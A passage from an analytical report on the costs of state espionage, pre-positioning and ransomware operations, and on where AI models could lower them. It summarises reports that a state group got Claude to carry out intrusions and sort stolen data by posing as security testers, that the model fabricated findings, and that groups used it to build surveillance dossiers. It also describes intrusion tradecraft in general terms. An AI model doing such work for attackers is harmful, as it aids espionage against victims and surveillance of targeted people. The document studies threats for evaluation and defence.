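where *N* is the number of systems the attacker reaches, *n* is the number it goes on to exploit, *m*₁ is very small and *m*₂ is large. The cheap first step goes a long way towards solving Herley's problem of finding the right targets, because the attacker can look at each one from the inside before spending much on it.

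Like SolarWinds, the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers were a wide compromise attributed to a state. The White House attributed them to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Microsoft estimated that about 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk, though that figure counts potential victims rather than confirmed ones.

Selecting only a few victims also lowers the risk of discovery. If one intrusion has a 1% chance of exposing the invented espionage operation and wasting its $2,000,000 of preparation, that risk adds $20,000 to the victim's marginal cost. Carlini and colleagues argue that an LLM's mistakes hardly matter to an attacker, since a 10% failure rate removes only 10% of the value. This is reasonable when a failure loses only that victim, but a single clumsy intrusion in the SolarWinds campaign could have alerted every other victim.

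Carlini and colleagues also doubt that language models would help states much. They argue that states already have all the resources they could need, and that the models of early 2025 were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The second argument is weak for a model like Claude Mythos Preview. The first is harder to judge, because it depends on why the Russians stopped at around 100 victims. If they lacked the staff to work through more networks, an AI model that did the work would have let them exploit more. If the remaining customers had nothing they wanted, making intrusions easier would have changed little, and if the Russians feared discovery, they needed stealth more than labour. GAO found that they chose customers of high intelligence value, which is consistent with all three explanations.

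## State operations: preparation, stealth and years of access

In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence broke into networks to read what was in them. Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, appears to have a different aim. Its known intrusions consist mostly of getting into a network, learning how it works and staying there, so they are useful for studying the cost of stealth and patience.

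The fullest public account is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued this advisory with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries. It draws on the US agencies' work at organisations that Volt Typhoon had broken into, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. At some of these organisations, investigators found signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years.

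### Where Volt Typhoon's effort goes

The advisory describes the group's work in enough detail to show what kind of effort falls under each of the seven cost headings, but it contains no budget.

Target selection takes a lot of study. Before breaking in, the group learns how the victim's network is laid out, what protects it, how its users normally behave and who the important IT staff are. Some of this knowledge is useful much later. In some cases the intruders may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login could have set off an alert. This precaution takes no extra work once the intruders know the victim's hours.

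The largest visible item under tooling is a relay network. Volt Typhoon passes its traffic through rented servers and hijacked routers in homes and small offices, so victims see connections from ordinary-looking addresses. Many of the routers were Cisco and NETGEAR models that their makers no longer supported, and they were infected with KV Botnet malware. A relay network is a fixed cost spread across many victims, but it doesn't last forever. The US government had already disrupted this one by the time the advisory came out.

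The group usually gains access through flaws in internet-facing devices, such as firewalls and routers. It often uses exploit code that anyone can download, although CISA also considers it adept at finding zero-days.

To spread, the intruders look for an administrator's password and use it to reach the domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole network. They copy its database of accounts and probably crack the scrambled passwords on their own machines. They can then log in as real users, which is also their main way of staying in the network.

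But passwords change, so the group has to return for new ones. It probably copied the account database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years, and it copied another victim's database twice in nine months. In another case, the intruders took a network administrator's browsing history and came back about four months later for the same person's saved passwords.

They take fairly little other data, and what they take tends to concern operational technology (OT), the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. In one case, they took diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear from the victim's file server. Understanding such documents well enough to use them requires engineers as well as hackers.

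State intrusions can move slowly. Over nine months at one water utility, the group moved to a file server, a domain controller and two management servers. One of these servers was next to the utility's operational technology, and connection details saved on it could have given the group access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. CISA reports no attempt to disrupt any of them.

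### What living off the land saves and what it costs

Volt Typhoon rarely uses malware once it is inside a network. Its operators type commands by hand, using the administration tools already on the victim's machines. Security specialists call this "living off the land".

A group that avoids custom malware saves the cost of developing it and is also less exposed. A defender who finds the group in one network has no custom program to search for in others, and has to look for odd behaviour instead.

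In exchange, the group needs more skilled labour for each victim. Malware can repeat the same steps on a thousand machines, but an operator who lives off the land has to know the tools as well as an administrator does and learn what normal activity looks like in each network. Even experienced operators don't get this right the first time. Industry researchers quoted in the advisory noticed that some of Volt Typhoon's commands looked exploratory, with the operators adjusting and repeating them.

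Living off the land shifts spending from fixed to marginal costs, because studying one water utility's network helps very little at the next. An AI model that wrote excellent malware would therefore save Volt Typhoon less than one that could navigate an unfamiliar network using the tools already there.

The other price is restraint. Suppose each command has a probability *p* of raising an alert that somebody follows up, independently of the others. The chance of being caught within *k* commands is then

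1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each command carries a 0.1% chance of being caught, an operator who issues 50 commands has a 5% chance of being caught, and one who issues 1,000 has a 63% chance. Real alerts aren't independent, and a careful operator can lower the risk per command as well as the number of commands, but the calculation still explains why the group does so little after stealing passwords. The group also learns more slowly as a result, so its operations take longer.

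The group doesn't always work this way. CISA also found records of selective log deletion and freely available tools, some of them disguised, for stealing passwords and relaying traffic. These tools still spared the group the work of writing its own.

### The upkeep of access that nobody uses

The US agencies concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war. They inferred this intent from the group's choice of victims, many of which hold little information of intelligence value, and from its habit of going quiet after stealing passwords. The group's interest in operational technology (OT) also supports the inference.

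Pre-positioned access has to be looked after. Suppose that breaking into one utility costs *a*, that maintaining the foothold costs *u* a year, and that the victim discovers and removes the intruders with probability *d* in any year. If they break in again each time at the same price, holding access for *T* years costs about

*a* + (*u* + *d*·*a*)·*T*

on average. With invented figures of $100,000 for *a*, $50,000 for *u* and 20% for *d*, five years of access cost $450,000, of which $350,000 comes after the first break-in. An AI model that halved the cost of breaking in would save 22% of the total, and one that halved the cost of upkeep would save 28%. If the intruders needed only one year, the order would reverse, with savings of 35% and 15%. The longer an attacker means to stay, the less a cheap way in is worth by comparison.

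In this model, halving the chance of discovery saves only 11%, but that figure is too low because the model treats each victim separately, and in practice one discovery can lead to others. The agencies and their industry partners first disclosed some of Volt Typhoon's activity in May 2023, and by February 2024 they had established that it was part of a much broader campaign.

The state gains nothing until it uses the access. Keeping a foothold for one more year makes sense only if the chance of needing it that year, multiplied by the value of the disruption, is greater than *u* + *d*·*a*, which is $70,000 in the example. If the chance is 2%, the disruption has to be worth more than $3.5 million to the attacker. This assumes the attacker can't wait for the crisis and break in then. It probably couldn't count on doing so, given the nine months at the water utility.

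Espionage access also takes work to maintain, but it yields intelligence early. A compromised mailbox produces new messages every day, and if they aren't useful, the intelligence service can drop the mailbox and reassign its staff. A state that has pre-positioned itself gets much less feedback. It can check that its passwords still work, but the only way to fully test whether it can shut down a pumping station is to shut one down, which would reveal its presence.

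Espionage and sabotage can require similar skills. GovConExec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks* reports on a joint advisory that warned of Chinese campaigns to gain long-term access to government, telecommunications and military networks. Long stays are therefore not unique to sabotage, and it can be hard to tell an intruder's purpose from its methods alone.

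### Three hundred days in a small utility

Volt Typhoon spent 300 days in the network of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serve two towns in Massachusetts, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, reports in its *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) that the intrusion lasted from February 2023 until shortly before Thanksgiving that year. It says the utility noticed the breach, while CyberInsider reports that the FBI alerted the utility.

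Dragos (2025), the industrial security company that investigated, found the intruders moving between machines close to the utility's OT. They were there to collect data on those systems, and they compromised no sensitive customer data. Dragos calls the group Voltzite and says it overlaps with Volt Typhoon.

The attackers needed few resources to get in. They used a firewall flaw that had been known for a year, according to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, which summarises a Dark Reading article. They didn't reach the OT network because the utility had separated it from the rest of its network. After roughly ten months, the group had information about the control systems but couldn't operate them, so its access might have been useless if a crisis had come that autumn.

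The 300 days reflect the utility's limited monitoring as well as the intruders' stealth. Dragos describes a small organisation with a limited view of its OT network and no specialists in securing it. Dragos has a commercial reason to stress this because it sells monitoring for such networks, but CISA likewise notes that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security. A group that can hide for 300 days in the Littleton utility might not be able to do so in a large bank. The five-year footholds have the same weakness as evidence of stealth, since the advisory doesn't name the victims or describe how closely they monitored their networks.

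### The organisation behind the operator

A state pays for more than the people who carry out its cyber operations. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) summarises his book *No Shortcuts*, which divides the needs of a military cyber command into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. More than 40 states had set up such commands by 2022, and he argues that most observers underestimate how much time and money an effective one takes.

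Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, considers people the most important of the five. A command needs people to find flaws, write tools, test them and run operations. It also needs staff to register accounts and buy equipment, strategists to set each operation's goals, and specialists to choose targets. Linguists and country experts help predict how people in the target organisation will react. Where the law constrains the command, lawyers review the plans. Some operations also need someone on site. Before the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic gathered intelligence on the centrifuges.

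Little of this work is specific to one victim. The same is true of what Smeets calls preparatory infrastructure, which includes databases of possible targets and cyber ranges for training and testing. The British agency GCHQ, for example, keeps a database of computers used by engineers and system administrators at network operation centres around the world, because these people have such broad access. Reconnaissance of this kind is a fixed cost, because the agency pays for it before knowing which operation will use it.

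Control infrastructure is the domain names, email addresses and servers that an attacker uses to run a particular operation and generally has to abandon if the operation fails. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Testing is another expense. The security expert Dan Geer, quoted by Smeets, thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter, and how to cope with it, than to find an exploitable flaw. Living off the land avoids part of this problem because the tools already work on the victim's machines.

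The cost of organisational structure is the hardest to estimate. According to an American University review of the book, a good structure brings resources and knowledge together, while one that blurs the line between military operations and espionage raises the risk of exposure. For instance, if a military unit and a spy service share tools and servers, an easily detected attack by one could cause the other to lose its covert access.

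Smeets describes what a capable military command needs, which is more than the minimum for breaking into a foreign ministry. Leaked records from two other organisations show that a state operation can fall well below that standard and still get results.

### Hackers on less than $1,000 a month

In February 2024 someone published more than 570 files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese police, intelligence and military clients. The files list about 80 overseas targets that the company appeared to have breached, according to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024). Many of i-Soon's hackers earned less than $1,000 a month. Its contracts with Chinese police ranged from $1,400 for small jobs to as much as $800,000 for multi-year deals.

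According to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024) by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, i-Soon advertised hacking teams of more than 70 people, with one group for security research, three for penetrating targets and one for basic support. That number comes from a sales presentation and is probably exaggerated, since HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* puts the whole company at roughly 70 employees.

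A campaign had four steps. The company agreed the target and goals with its client, assembled a team and chose or built the tools, entered the target's systems to take the data, and supported the client afterwards. For well-protected targets, it also supplied inside knowledge of the victim's security. This resembles Smeets's division of labour on a small budget, with the strategy left to the client.

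i-Soon saved most on exploits. HarfangLab found no sign that the company could develop its own, and judged its methods generally crude, with a lot of phishing. In one chat, staff expected the authorities to pass on flaws discovered at a Chinese hacking competition. These came only as demonstrations, and turning them into reliable exploits would have taken resources the company seems to have lacked, so the staff decided to wait until working versions spread. Recorded Future (2024) sees the leak as support for a long-held belief that separate Chinese groups share private malware and exploits, some of them under commercial arrangements. Sharing divides the fixed cost of a tool among several organisations, and an estimate that charges the whole of it to one operation will be too high.

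How much AI could save depends on the wages it replaces. An i-Soon hacker on $1,000 a month costs about $50 a day before overheads, compared with $2,000 a day for the standard expert in Google's survey. If an AI model did the same day's work for $50, it would save the expert's employer about 97% and i-Soon nothing. Wages also affect how large purchases are relative to labour. Fancy Bear's $95,000 would pay the standard expert for about ten weeks, but an i-Soon hacker for nearly eight years.

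i-Soon could still have gained from AI. BfV found that the company struggled to hire qualified staff, and The Day reports that it repeatedly failed to extract data from government agencies and that clients were often unimpressed with what it delivered. A company like this, with cheap labour but a shortage of skill, would gain more from a model that could do what its staff can't (capability uplift) than from one that did their present work faster.

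A second leak, in October 2025, exposed Charming Kitten, also called APT35. DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025) attributes the group to the intelligence organisation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Its operators were salaried staff in a central office with attendance logs. Each month they reported their hours, the tasks they had completed and their phishing success rates, and supervisors reviewed and signed the reports. Separate teams developed exploits, stole and reused passwords, ran phishing campaigns, and monitored compromised mailboxes. According to DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* (2025), one person drafted the request for a server, another recorded the cost in euros and a supervisor approved it before a technician could use the machine.

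Supervision also costs money, and it can discourage stealth. An operator whose monthly report counts stolen passwords has little reason to leave a network alone for four months, as Volt Typhoon's operators sometimes do. Charming Kitten's security was also poor. Weeks after the leak, DomainTools still found live servers and working passwords that the group had not cleaned up.

### If state intrusions are so cheap

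Contrary to the usual picture of state hacking, these cases suggest that state operations may not be expensive at all, and may differ from crime only in who funds them. Volt Typhoon often uses public exploit code, and it entered Littleton through a year-old flaw. i-Soon relied on phishing. From May 2022, Charming Kitten ran a campaign against Exchange email servers using known flaws. Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days, and that other ways in are easier, less risky and often more productive. Smeets quotes him to argue that people exaggerate the importance of zero-days.

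The objection is mostly right about access, because defenders are slow to close known flaws, especially in industrial equipment. Smeets reports that vendors take an average of 150 days to fix flaws in supervisory control systems, against just over a month for medium-severity flaws in web applications. Customers then take more time to install the fix. A state that can afford zero-days has good reason to save them for targets it can't get into any other way.

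Because getting in was easy for Volt Typhoon, a larger share of the effort went into studying the network, staying unnoticed and renewing access. The advisory's evidence of repeated visits over several years is hard to reconcile with a low-effort campaign, even if some of the victims were easy to hide from.

The contractor i-Soon's work could be cheap until someone had to make sense of the stolen data. HarfangLab concludes that processing data was a bigger problem for the company than breaking in. State operations therefore differ in where their costs fall. Pre-positioning requires spending on stealth and upkeep, while contractors who collect in bulk can rely on crude intrusions and spend more on processing the data.

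The public record is also biased in a way that is difficult to correct. Investigators can describe only the operations they find, and careless ones are presumably easier to find. Expensive, quiet operations may therefore be under-represented, which would make state hacking look cheaper than it is. However, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* notes that past operations often turn out messier and less successful than the news coverage suggested.

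### Which AI skills would help an intruder who stays

CISA's account of Volt Typhoon describes people typing commands, so any claim about what AI would add has to be inferred from the work they do. Three skills stand out for this kind of operation.

To sustain a long operation, a model would need to keep an accurate picture of a network for months, notice what has changed since its last visit, and renew its access before the old passwords stop working. This is different from completing a long task in one sitting, because the model does no work for most of that time and the difficulty is in resuming correctly after each gap.

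Blending in is a separate skill. The model has to learn from logs and user behaviour what normal activity looks like, and keep its own activity within that range. Often the right decision is to do nothing. An agent that tries many commands quickly would do well on a puzzle but badly in an operation that depends on stealth. If each command carried a 0.1% risk of detection, the agent would probably be caught within its first thousand commands.

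Another task is adapting to a particular network. The model can't rely on a familiar set of tools, and it may have to interpret a substation's wiring diagram or work out which of several servers is next to the control systems. Volt Typhoon has to repeat this work for every victim, so a model that did it well would reduce the labour needed for each additional foothold. As with the SolarWinds intruders, whether the group would then maintain access to more networks depends on whether it is limited by a shortage of skilled staff or by fear of discovery.

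An old flaw was enough to get into Littleton, so finding new flaws matters less for victims like it. Against an organisation that patches promptly and monitors its network, an intruder may need a zero-day to get in and would still need the other three skills to stay.

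## Turning stolen data into intelligence

When an intelligence service copies a ministry's mail, it gets a large number of files, most of them useless to it. Someone has to find the useful ones and turn them into a short report that a minister or military planner can act on. HarfangLab found that i-Soon had more trouble processing data than breaking in, which suggests that processing can be the harder part of a bulk collection operation.

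Somebody first has to store the stolen mailboxes, databases and scanned documents, convert them to a common format and remove duplicates so that analysts can search them together. Some files also need decrypting, and many need translating. Analysts then search for the names and subjects their customers have asked about. Much of what they find means little until they link it to other data they hold. A hotel booking, for example, becomes interesting when the guest's name also appears in a stolen personnel file. Finally, analysts decide whether each item is true, new and important, and write up the few that are. Collection triage, which means sorting stolen data to find the small part worth an analyst's time, covers the searching and the first judgement of value.

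### Why studies of intrusions miss this work

Investigators reconstruct an intrusion mostly from traces on the victim's machines, and those traces end when the data leaves. Datasets organised by ATT&CK's categories also leave out what happens next, because none of the categories covers reading the stolen data.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK's categories to classify 13,873 actions taken by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. Of those accounts, 55.9% had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to take data from compromised machines, but exfiltration made up only 2.8% of the actions. Neither figure measures how many attackers had Claude read the data afterwards.

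The limited evidence comes from the attackers' side, through leaks, court papers and intelligence officials. AI companies have recently become another source, because an attacker who uses a hosted model to read stolen files does so on the company's servers, where its investigators may notice.

### What i-Soon charged for an inbox

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of i-Soon staff, which became public in March 2025, alleges that the company charged China's state security and police ministries the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked, plus an additional fee if they wanted the contents analysed. The indictment doesn't give the amount of that fee, so we can't tell what share of an operation's cost goes on analysis. But i-Soon evidently sold access to an inbox and analysis of its contents separately.

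The inbox price also differs from the cost of breaking in, because i-Soon charged for successes and so the price had to cover its failures. In one failure, i-Soon ran a phishing campaign against more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got nothing.

i-Soon had broken into the website of a New York newspaper opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. It allegedly picked out the internet addresses of visitors inside China and sold the police a spreadsheet of them. The police were trying to locate dissidents, and the unprocessed records would have been much less useful to them.

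i-Soon sometimes stole data on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards. It worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, so it had to know enough about each haul to guess which bureau might want it. In one case, its staff got into about 200 email accounts at an American religious organisation, and members of the conspiracy then tried to sell access to the ministries. At the alleged prices, 200 inboxes would cost between $2 million and $15 million. The largest police contracts in the leaked i-Soon files were worth about $800,000, so buyers probably paid much less per inbox for bulk hauls than for a person they had asked for by name.

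### Passing the work to someone else

Some Chinese agencies reportedly hand the heaviest processing of stolen data to companies that had no part in the hacking. *Tech giants are giving China a vital edge in espionage*, a 2020 Foreign Policy article reprinted by The Business Standard, reports that the spy services order private firms to "condition" huge sets of stolen data and return the results. The article relies largely on unnamed current and former US officials, who have reasons to present a rival's companies as working for the state. Alibaba and Baidu, which one official named, did not respond to requests for comment.

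If the officials are right, the firms bear part of the cost, and that part may not appear in the spy agency's budget. A former counterintelligence executive said that employees at some of the firms resented the extra work. American agencies can't compel companies to do such work, so they have had to build the capacity themselves.

After Chinese hackers stole records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, US officials wanted to work out what China now knew about Americans, which meant processing the same data. It "took us forever to condition", a senior intelligence official said. The Americans were working on their own government's records, so they presumably had little to decrypt or translate, whereas a foreign service would have had to do both. The official gave no figure and described a delay, which is weaker evidence than a backlog that an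 agency never managed to read. Still, the remark suggests that even a rich intelligence service can find processing slow.

This effort can produce valuable intelligence. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reports that US officials believed Chinese intelligence had identified undercover American officers by combining several stolen datasets. One former official called it "a big-data problem". The value of a stolen dataset therefore depends partly on what other data the intelligence service holds, so a state that has been collecting for years can learn more from the same theft than a newcomer can.

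### A million messages

Suppose an intelligence service steals one million messages, of which 1,000 are useful, and an analyst takes 36 seconds to read each message. Reading all one million would take 10,000 hours. An analyst who reads for five hours a day, 250 days a year, reads for 1,250 hours a year, so the job would take eight analysts a year.

Now suppose a filter reads the messages first. It has a miss rate of 10%, meaning that it discards one in ten of the valuable messages, and a false-alarm rate of 2%, meaning that it passes on one in fifty of the worthless ones. If *N* is the number of messages, *w* the share worth having, *q* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the analysts have to read

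*N* × [*w*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *w*)*f*]

messages. That comes to 900 valuable messages and 19,980 worthless ones, or about 209 hours of reading, which one analyst can do in two months. Halving the false-alarm rate would cut the reading nearly in half. Halving the miss rate would save no labour at all, but it would recover 50 valuable messages.

Using a model would save a lot of money even where wages are low. At i-Soon's $50 a day, it would cost $100,000 for analysts to read a million messages. At the $0.75 per million input tokens listed for GPT-5.4 mini, a model could read them for $225 if they averaged 300 tokens each, plus a little for its answers. The remaining human reading would cost about $2,100. On these assumptions, the model could read as many messages as an analyst does in a day for about 11 cents.

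If every valuable message also takes an hour to check against other sources and write up, the total falls from 11,000 hours to about 1,109, a saving of 90%. Checking and writing take up four-fifths of the remaining hours, so a better filter would help very little.

### GTG-1002

Attackers were trying to use AI for this work by early 2025, when Rodriguez and colleagues listed searching for sensitive documents among real attempts at misuse. The most detailed account of an AI model doing it for a state is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model write and run programs, against roughly 30 organisations, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

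The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps, such as what data to take. Claude worked most autonomously when collecting data. At one technology company, the operators had it query databases, pick out proprietary information and sort its findings by intelligence value.

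Anthropic illustrates this with a database theft in which the model worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Only the last three of the model's nine steps were triage: looking for intelligence value, sorting by sensitivity and usefulness, and writing a summary. The reported times also cover earlier steps such as logging in and downloading the data, so the time spent on triage alone is unknown. Much of the material was user accounts and passwords, which are easier to sort than diplomatic correspondence.

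The model also made things up. It often overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the group had to validate every result carefully, which is hard to fit into 5 to 20 minutes of human review. A person can check these errors quickly by trying the password or searching the web, but an invented claim about what a minister intends to do could take days to disprove, or could go into a report unchecked.

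Anthropic also publishes no calculation for the 80–90%, which it bases on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't define a unit of work. The model took in far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic treats as confirmation that it was analysing stolen material. This gap shows that the model condensed the data, but not that it kept the right parts. The company names no victims and publishes no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that would let outsiders check its account. It also sells the model and uses the report to recommend AI for defence. Its admission about fabricated results makes the report somewhat more credible, since it makes both the attack and the product look less impressive.

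The account is good evidence that a state group tried to automate triage while leaving approvals to people. Anthropic could not see whether the group's customers learned anything useful.

### More reading by fewer people

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that the company connects with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind SolarWinds. The group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also spent several days taking apart the stolen software for a drone's vision system, and worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced model. This would normally need engineers. The group also combined guest records stolen from hotel management systems with data from the guests' own devices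 to decide whom to target next.

Other cases suggest that far fewer people can do this work. In a Chinese intelligence operation on religious affairs, one person ran four streams of work with Claude, which translated sources and filled in templates for dossiers on clergy and exiles. Anthropic says that a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Most of its material was public rather than stolen, and the number of dossiers doesn't show whether they were accurate.

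In another case, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to investigate Uyghurs in Syria. Separate tools had extracted chats from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude matched identities across the platforms and picked out people the operator might be able to recruit because they were under financial stress or separated from their families. It also translated replies as they came in. This is capability uplift for an operation short of linguists, because the operator could not otherwise have read the messages quickly.

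Some of the work involves building tools rather than reading. A single French-speaking hacktivist built a search engine for tens of millions of records, taken from earlier breaches and the hacktivist's own thefts, so that anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The engine only had to be built once, and adding another stolen database to it would presumably take little work.

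Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases can't show how common such work is. They also leave out anyone who analyses stolen data on their own machines. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system, but the system writes its dossiers with a model that runs locally. Anthropic could ban the consultant's account but couldn't switch off the system or see what it produced.

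Reducing the work of reading stolen data could also let a state pursue more victims. If a shortage of analysts limited the SolarWinds operation, a model that did the triage would have helped the Russians exploit more victims, even if it couldn't hack.

### What a test of triage should measure

An extortionist needs to read far less of the stolen data than a spy does. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic also caught using Claude, took more than a terabyte from one technology company and posted it on a public website to press for payment. An extortionist can count the payment cards in stolen data with a simple pattern search and use the number to frighten the victim.

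Suppose the extortionist has the same million messages and wants ten alarming ones to attach to a demand. The table compares the filter described above ("thorough") with one that discards 90% of the valuable messages but has a false-alarm rate of only 0.2% ("selective").

| Method | Hours to read everything passed on | Valuable messages found | Hours to find the first ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
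| No filter | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Thorough filter | 209 | 900 | 2.3 |
| Selective filter | 21 | 100 | 2.1 |

The selective filter is slightly better for the extortionist and very bad for the spy, who loses 900 valuable messages. A single score for "finding sensitive documents" would hide this difference. For extortion, a test can measure how quickly the model produces a few alarming items. For espionage, it has to measure the miss rate, so testers must know every valuable item in the collection beforehand, probably by writing and planting the items themselves. Some of these items should look dull on their own and matter only when combined with another file, because analysts link stolen datasets this way. Testers should also count fabricated findings separately from false alarms, because an analyst can dismiss a worthless message in seconds but may need longer to catch a fabrication.

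Rodriguez and colleagues suggest four measures of how far a model cuts an attacker's costs: the time it takes compared with people or existing tools, its success rate, the skill its user needs, and how well it repeats the task against other targets. For triage, the existing tools should include the document-review software that lawyers use, which an intelligence service can also buy, and the time should include people checking the model's work. Repeating the test on a new collection, in another language and with different requirements, would show whether the model can sort whatever an operation brings in or only material the testers prepared it for.

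A test set also has to contain a realistic proportion of valuable messages. If 100 out of 1,000 messages were valuable, the thorough filter would select 90 of them and 18 worthless ones, so 83% of its selections would be valuable. With the same error rates, about 4% of the messages it selected from the million stolen ones would be valuable.

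## Ransomware: who pays for access, intrusion and extortion

An intelligence service pays for its operations out of one budget, even when it hires a contractor such as i-Soon to do the hacking. Ransomware criminals more often work as separate businesses that buy from one another. One breaks into a company's network and sells the access. Another uses that access to explore the network, steal files and lock the machines. A third supplies the malware and takes a share of the ransom. An AI model that makes one phase cheaper could therefore be worth a lot to one of these businesses and nothing to the others.

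### Five jobs in one attack

In ransomware-as-a-service, an operator supplies malware and payment sites, and affiliates carry out the intrusions for a share of the ransom. Several kinds of specialist work with them, according to DarkOwl's *Ransomware Affiliate Programs* (2026). The table follows one attack from the first stolen password to money the criminals can spend.

| Job | Supplies | Spends on | Receives |
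| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial access broker | A working way into the victim's network | Finding and testing stolen passwords and exposed systems | A fixed price, or a commission on the ransom |
| Affiliate | The intrusion itself, from exploring the network to theft and encryption | Access, tools and skilled labour | Usually 70–80% of the ransom |
| Operator | Ransomware, a leak site for publishing stolen files, technical support | Programmers, servers, recruiting affiliates | Usually 20–30% of the ransom |
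| Negotiator | Pressure on the victim, and a price | Hours of messages and calls | A fee, or part of someone else's share |
| Launderer | Spendable money in exchange for traceable cryptocurrency | Accounts, and the risk of arrest | A fee out of the ransom |

One person often does several of these jobs. The Gentlemen, one of the two most active groups of 2026, leave negotiation to their affiliates, according to their recruitment advert in Flare's *The Ransomware Franchise Wars* (2026). Their rival DragonForce offers affiliates storage for stolen files, a free telephone service and help with cracking passwords. Qilin, the other of the two most active groups, has announced a call centre to contact victims' clients in seven languages and a legal department to report victims' regulatory violations to the authorities, according to Group-IB (2026). Criminals exaggerate in adverts, but the services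 offered suggest that affiliates want help with getting paid as well as with the intrusion.

The operator's costs are mostly fixed. Once the ransomware and the leak site work, adding another affiliate costs little. Conti, whose internal chats leaked in 2022, paid programmers and managers regular salaries, which it owed whether or not victims paid. Newer operators seem to need fewer people. The security company Check Point counted a core team of about nine from The Gentlemen's leaked chats and systems. The group's administrator used AI coding tools, including DeepSeek and Qwen, to build its management panel in about three days, according to @IT's *2026年上半期ランサムウェア動向まとめ アサヒを襲ったQilinが首位* (2026).

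Much less is known about what negotiators and launderers earn. The launderer's fee comes out of money the others have already extorted, so a 10% fee on the whole ransom cuts each of their incomes by 10%.

### The price of a way in

*Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, reports a mean asking price of $113,275 for access to a company's network. Rapid7 calculated this from five criminal forums in the second half of 2025. Its figure for the year before was $2,726.

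Most of that increase probably comes from Rapid7 changing which forums it counted. It added DarkForums and RAMP, which together had 429 of the 530 sale threads. Sellers on DarkForums asked far more than those on any other forum. RAMP is an invitation-only forum used by brokers, affiliates and money launderers, and sellers there asked for almost $6,400 on average. If every thread named a price, and sellers on the three smaller forums asked for about as much as those on RAMP, the average asking price on DarkForums must have been roughly $263,000.

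A few very high asking prices would barely affect a median, but Rapid7 doesn't publish one. More than half of the threads were on forums other than DarkForums, so the median was probably much closer to RAMP's $6,400 than to $113,275.

These are also only asking prices. The Record reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, identified about $14 million paid to access brokers. That would have bought access to about 124 networks at $113,275 each, or about 2,200 at $6,400 each. The true total is higher, because Chainalysis can count only payments to accounts it has linked to brokers. Still, the broker payments it identified were less than 2% of the roughly $820 million it found in ransom payments in 2025.

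A third, even lower estimate comes from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, which put the average price of access at about $1,400 in 2023 and $439 in 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives almost identical prices and attributes the fall to AI agents that automate break-ins and flood the market with access. AI may have contributed, but if the fall began in 2023, some of it probably came before agents were good enough to automate break-ins.

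The level of access for sale also varies. About 43% of the listings that specified a level of permission offered an ordinary user's account, and 32% offered a domain administrator's, which can control machines across the whole network. An affiliate who buys a domain administrator's account is also paying the broker for some of the work needed to spread through the network. Group-IB found that the most valuable access was moving to private sales, which the forum averages don't include. Some affiliates don't need a broker, because The Gentlemen group gives its affiliates a database of about 14,700 firewalls it has already compromised.

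Brokers can also take a commission on the ransom, which shifts some risk onto them because they earn nothing if the victim refuses to pay. DragonForce runs a marketplace where affiliates can get access either way. In 2025 a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom, and later 25%, for access through the employee's work computer, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026).

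### Why affiliates keep most of the ransom

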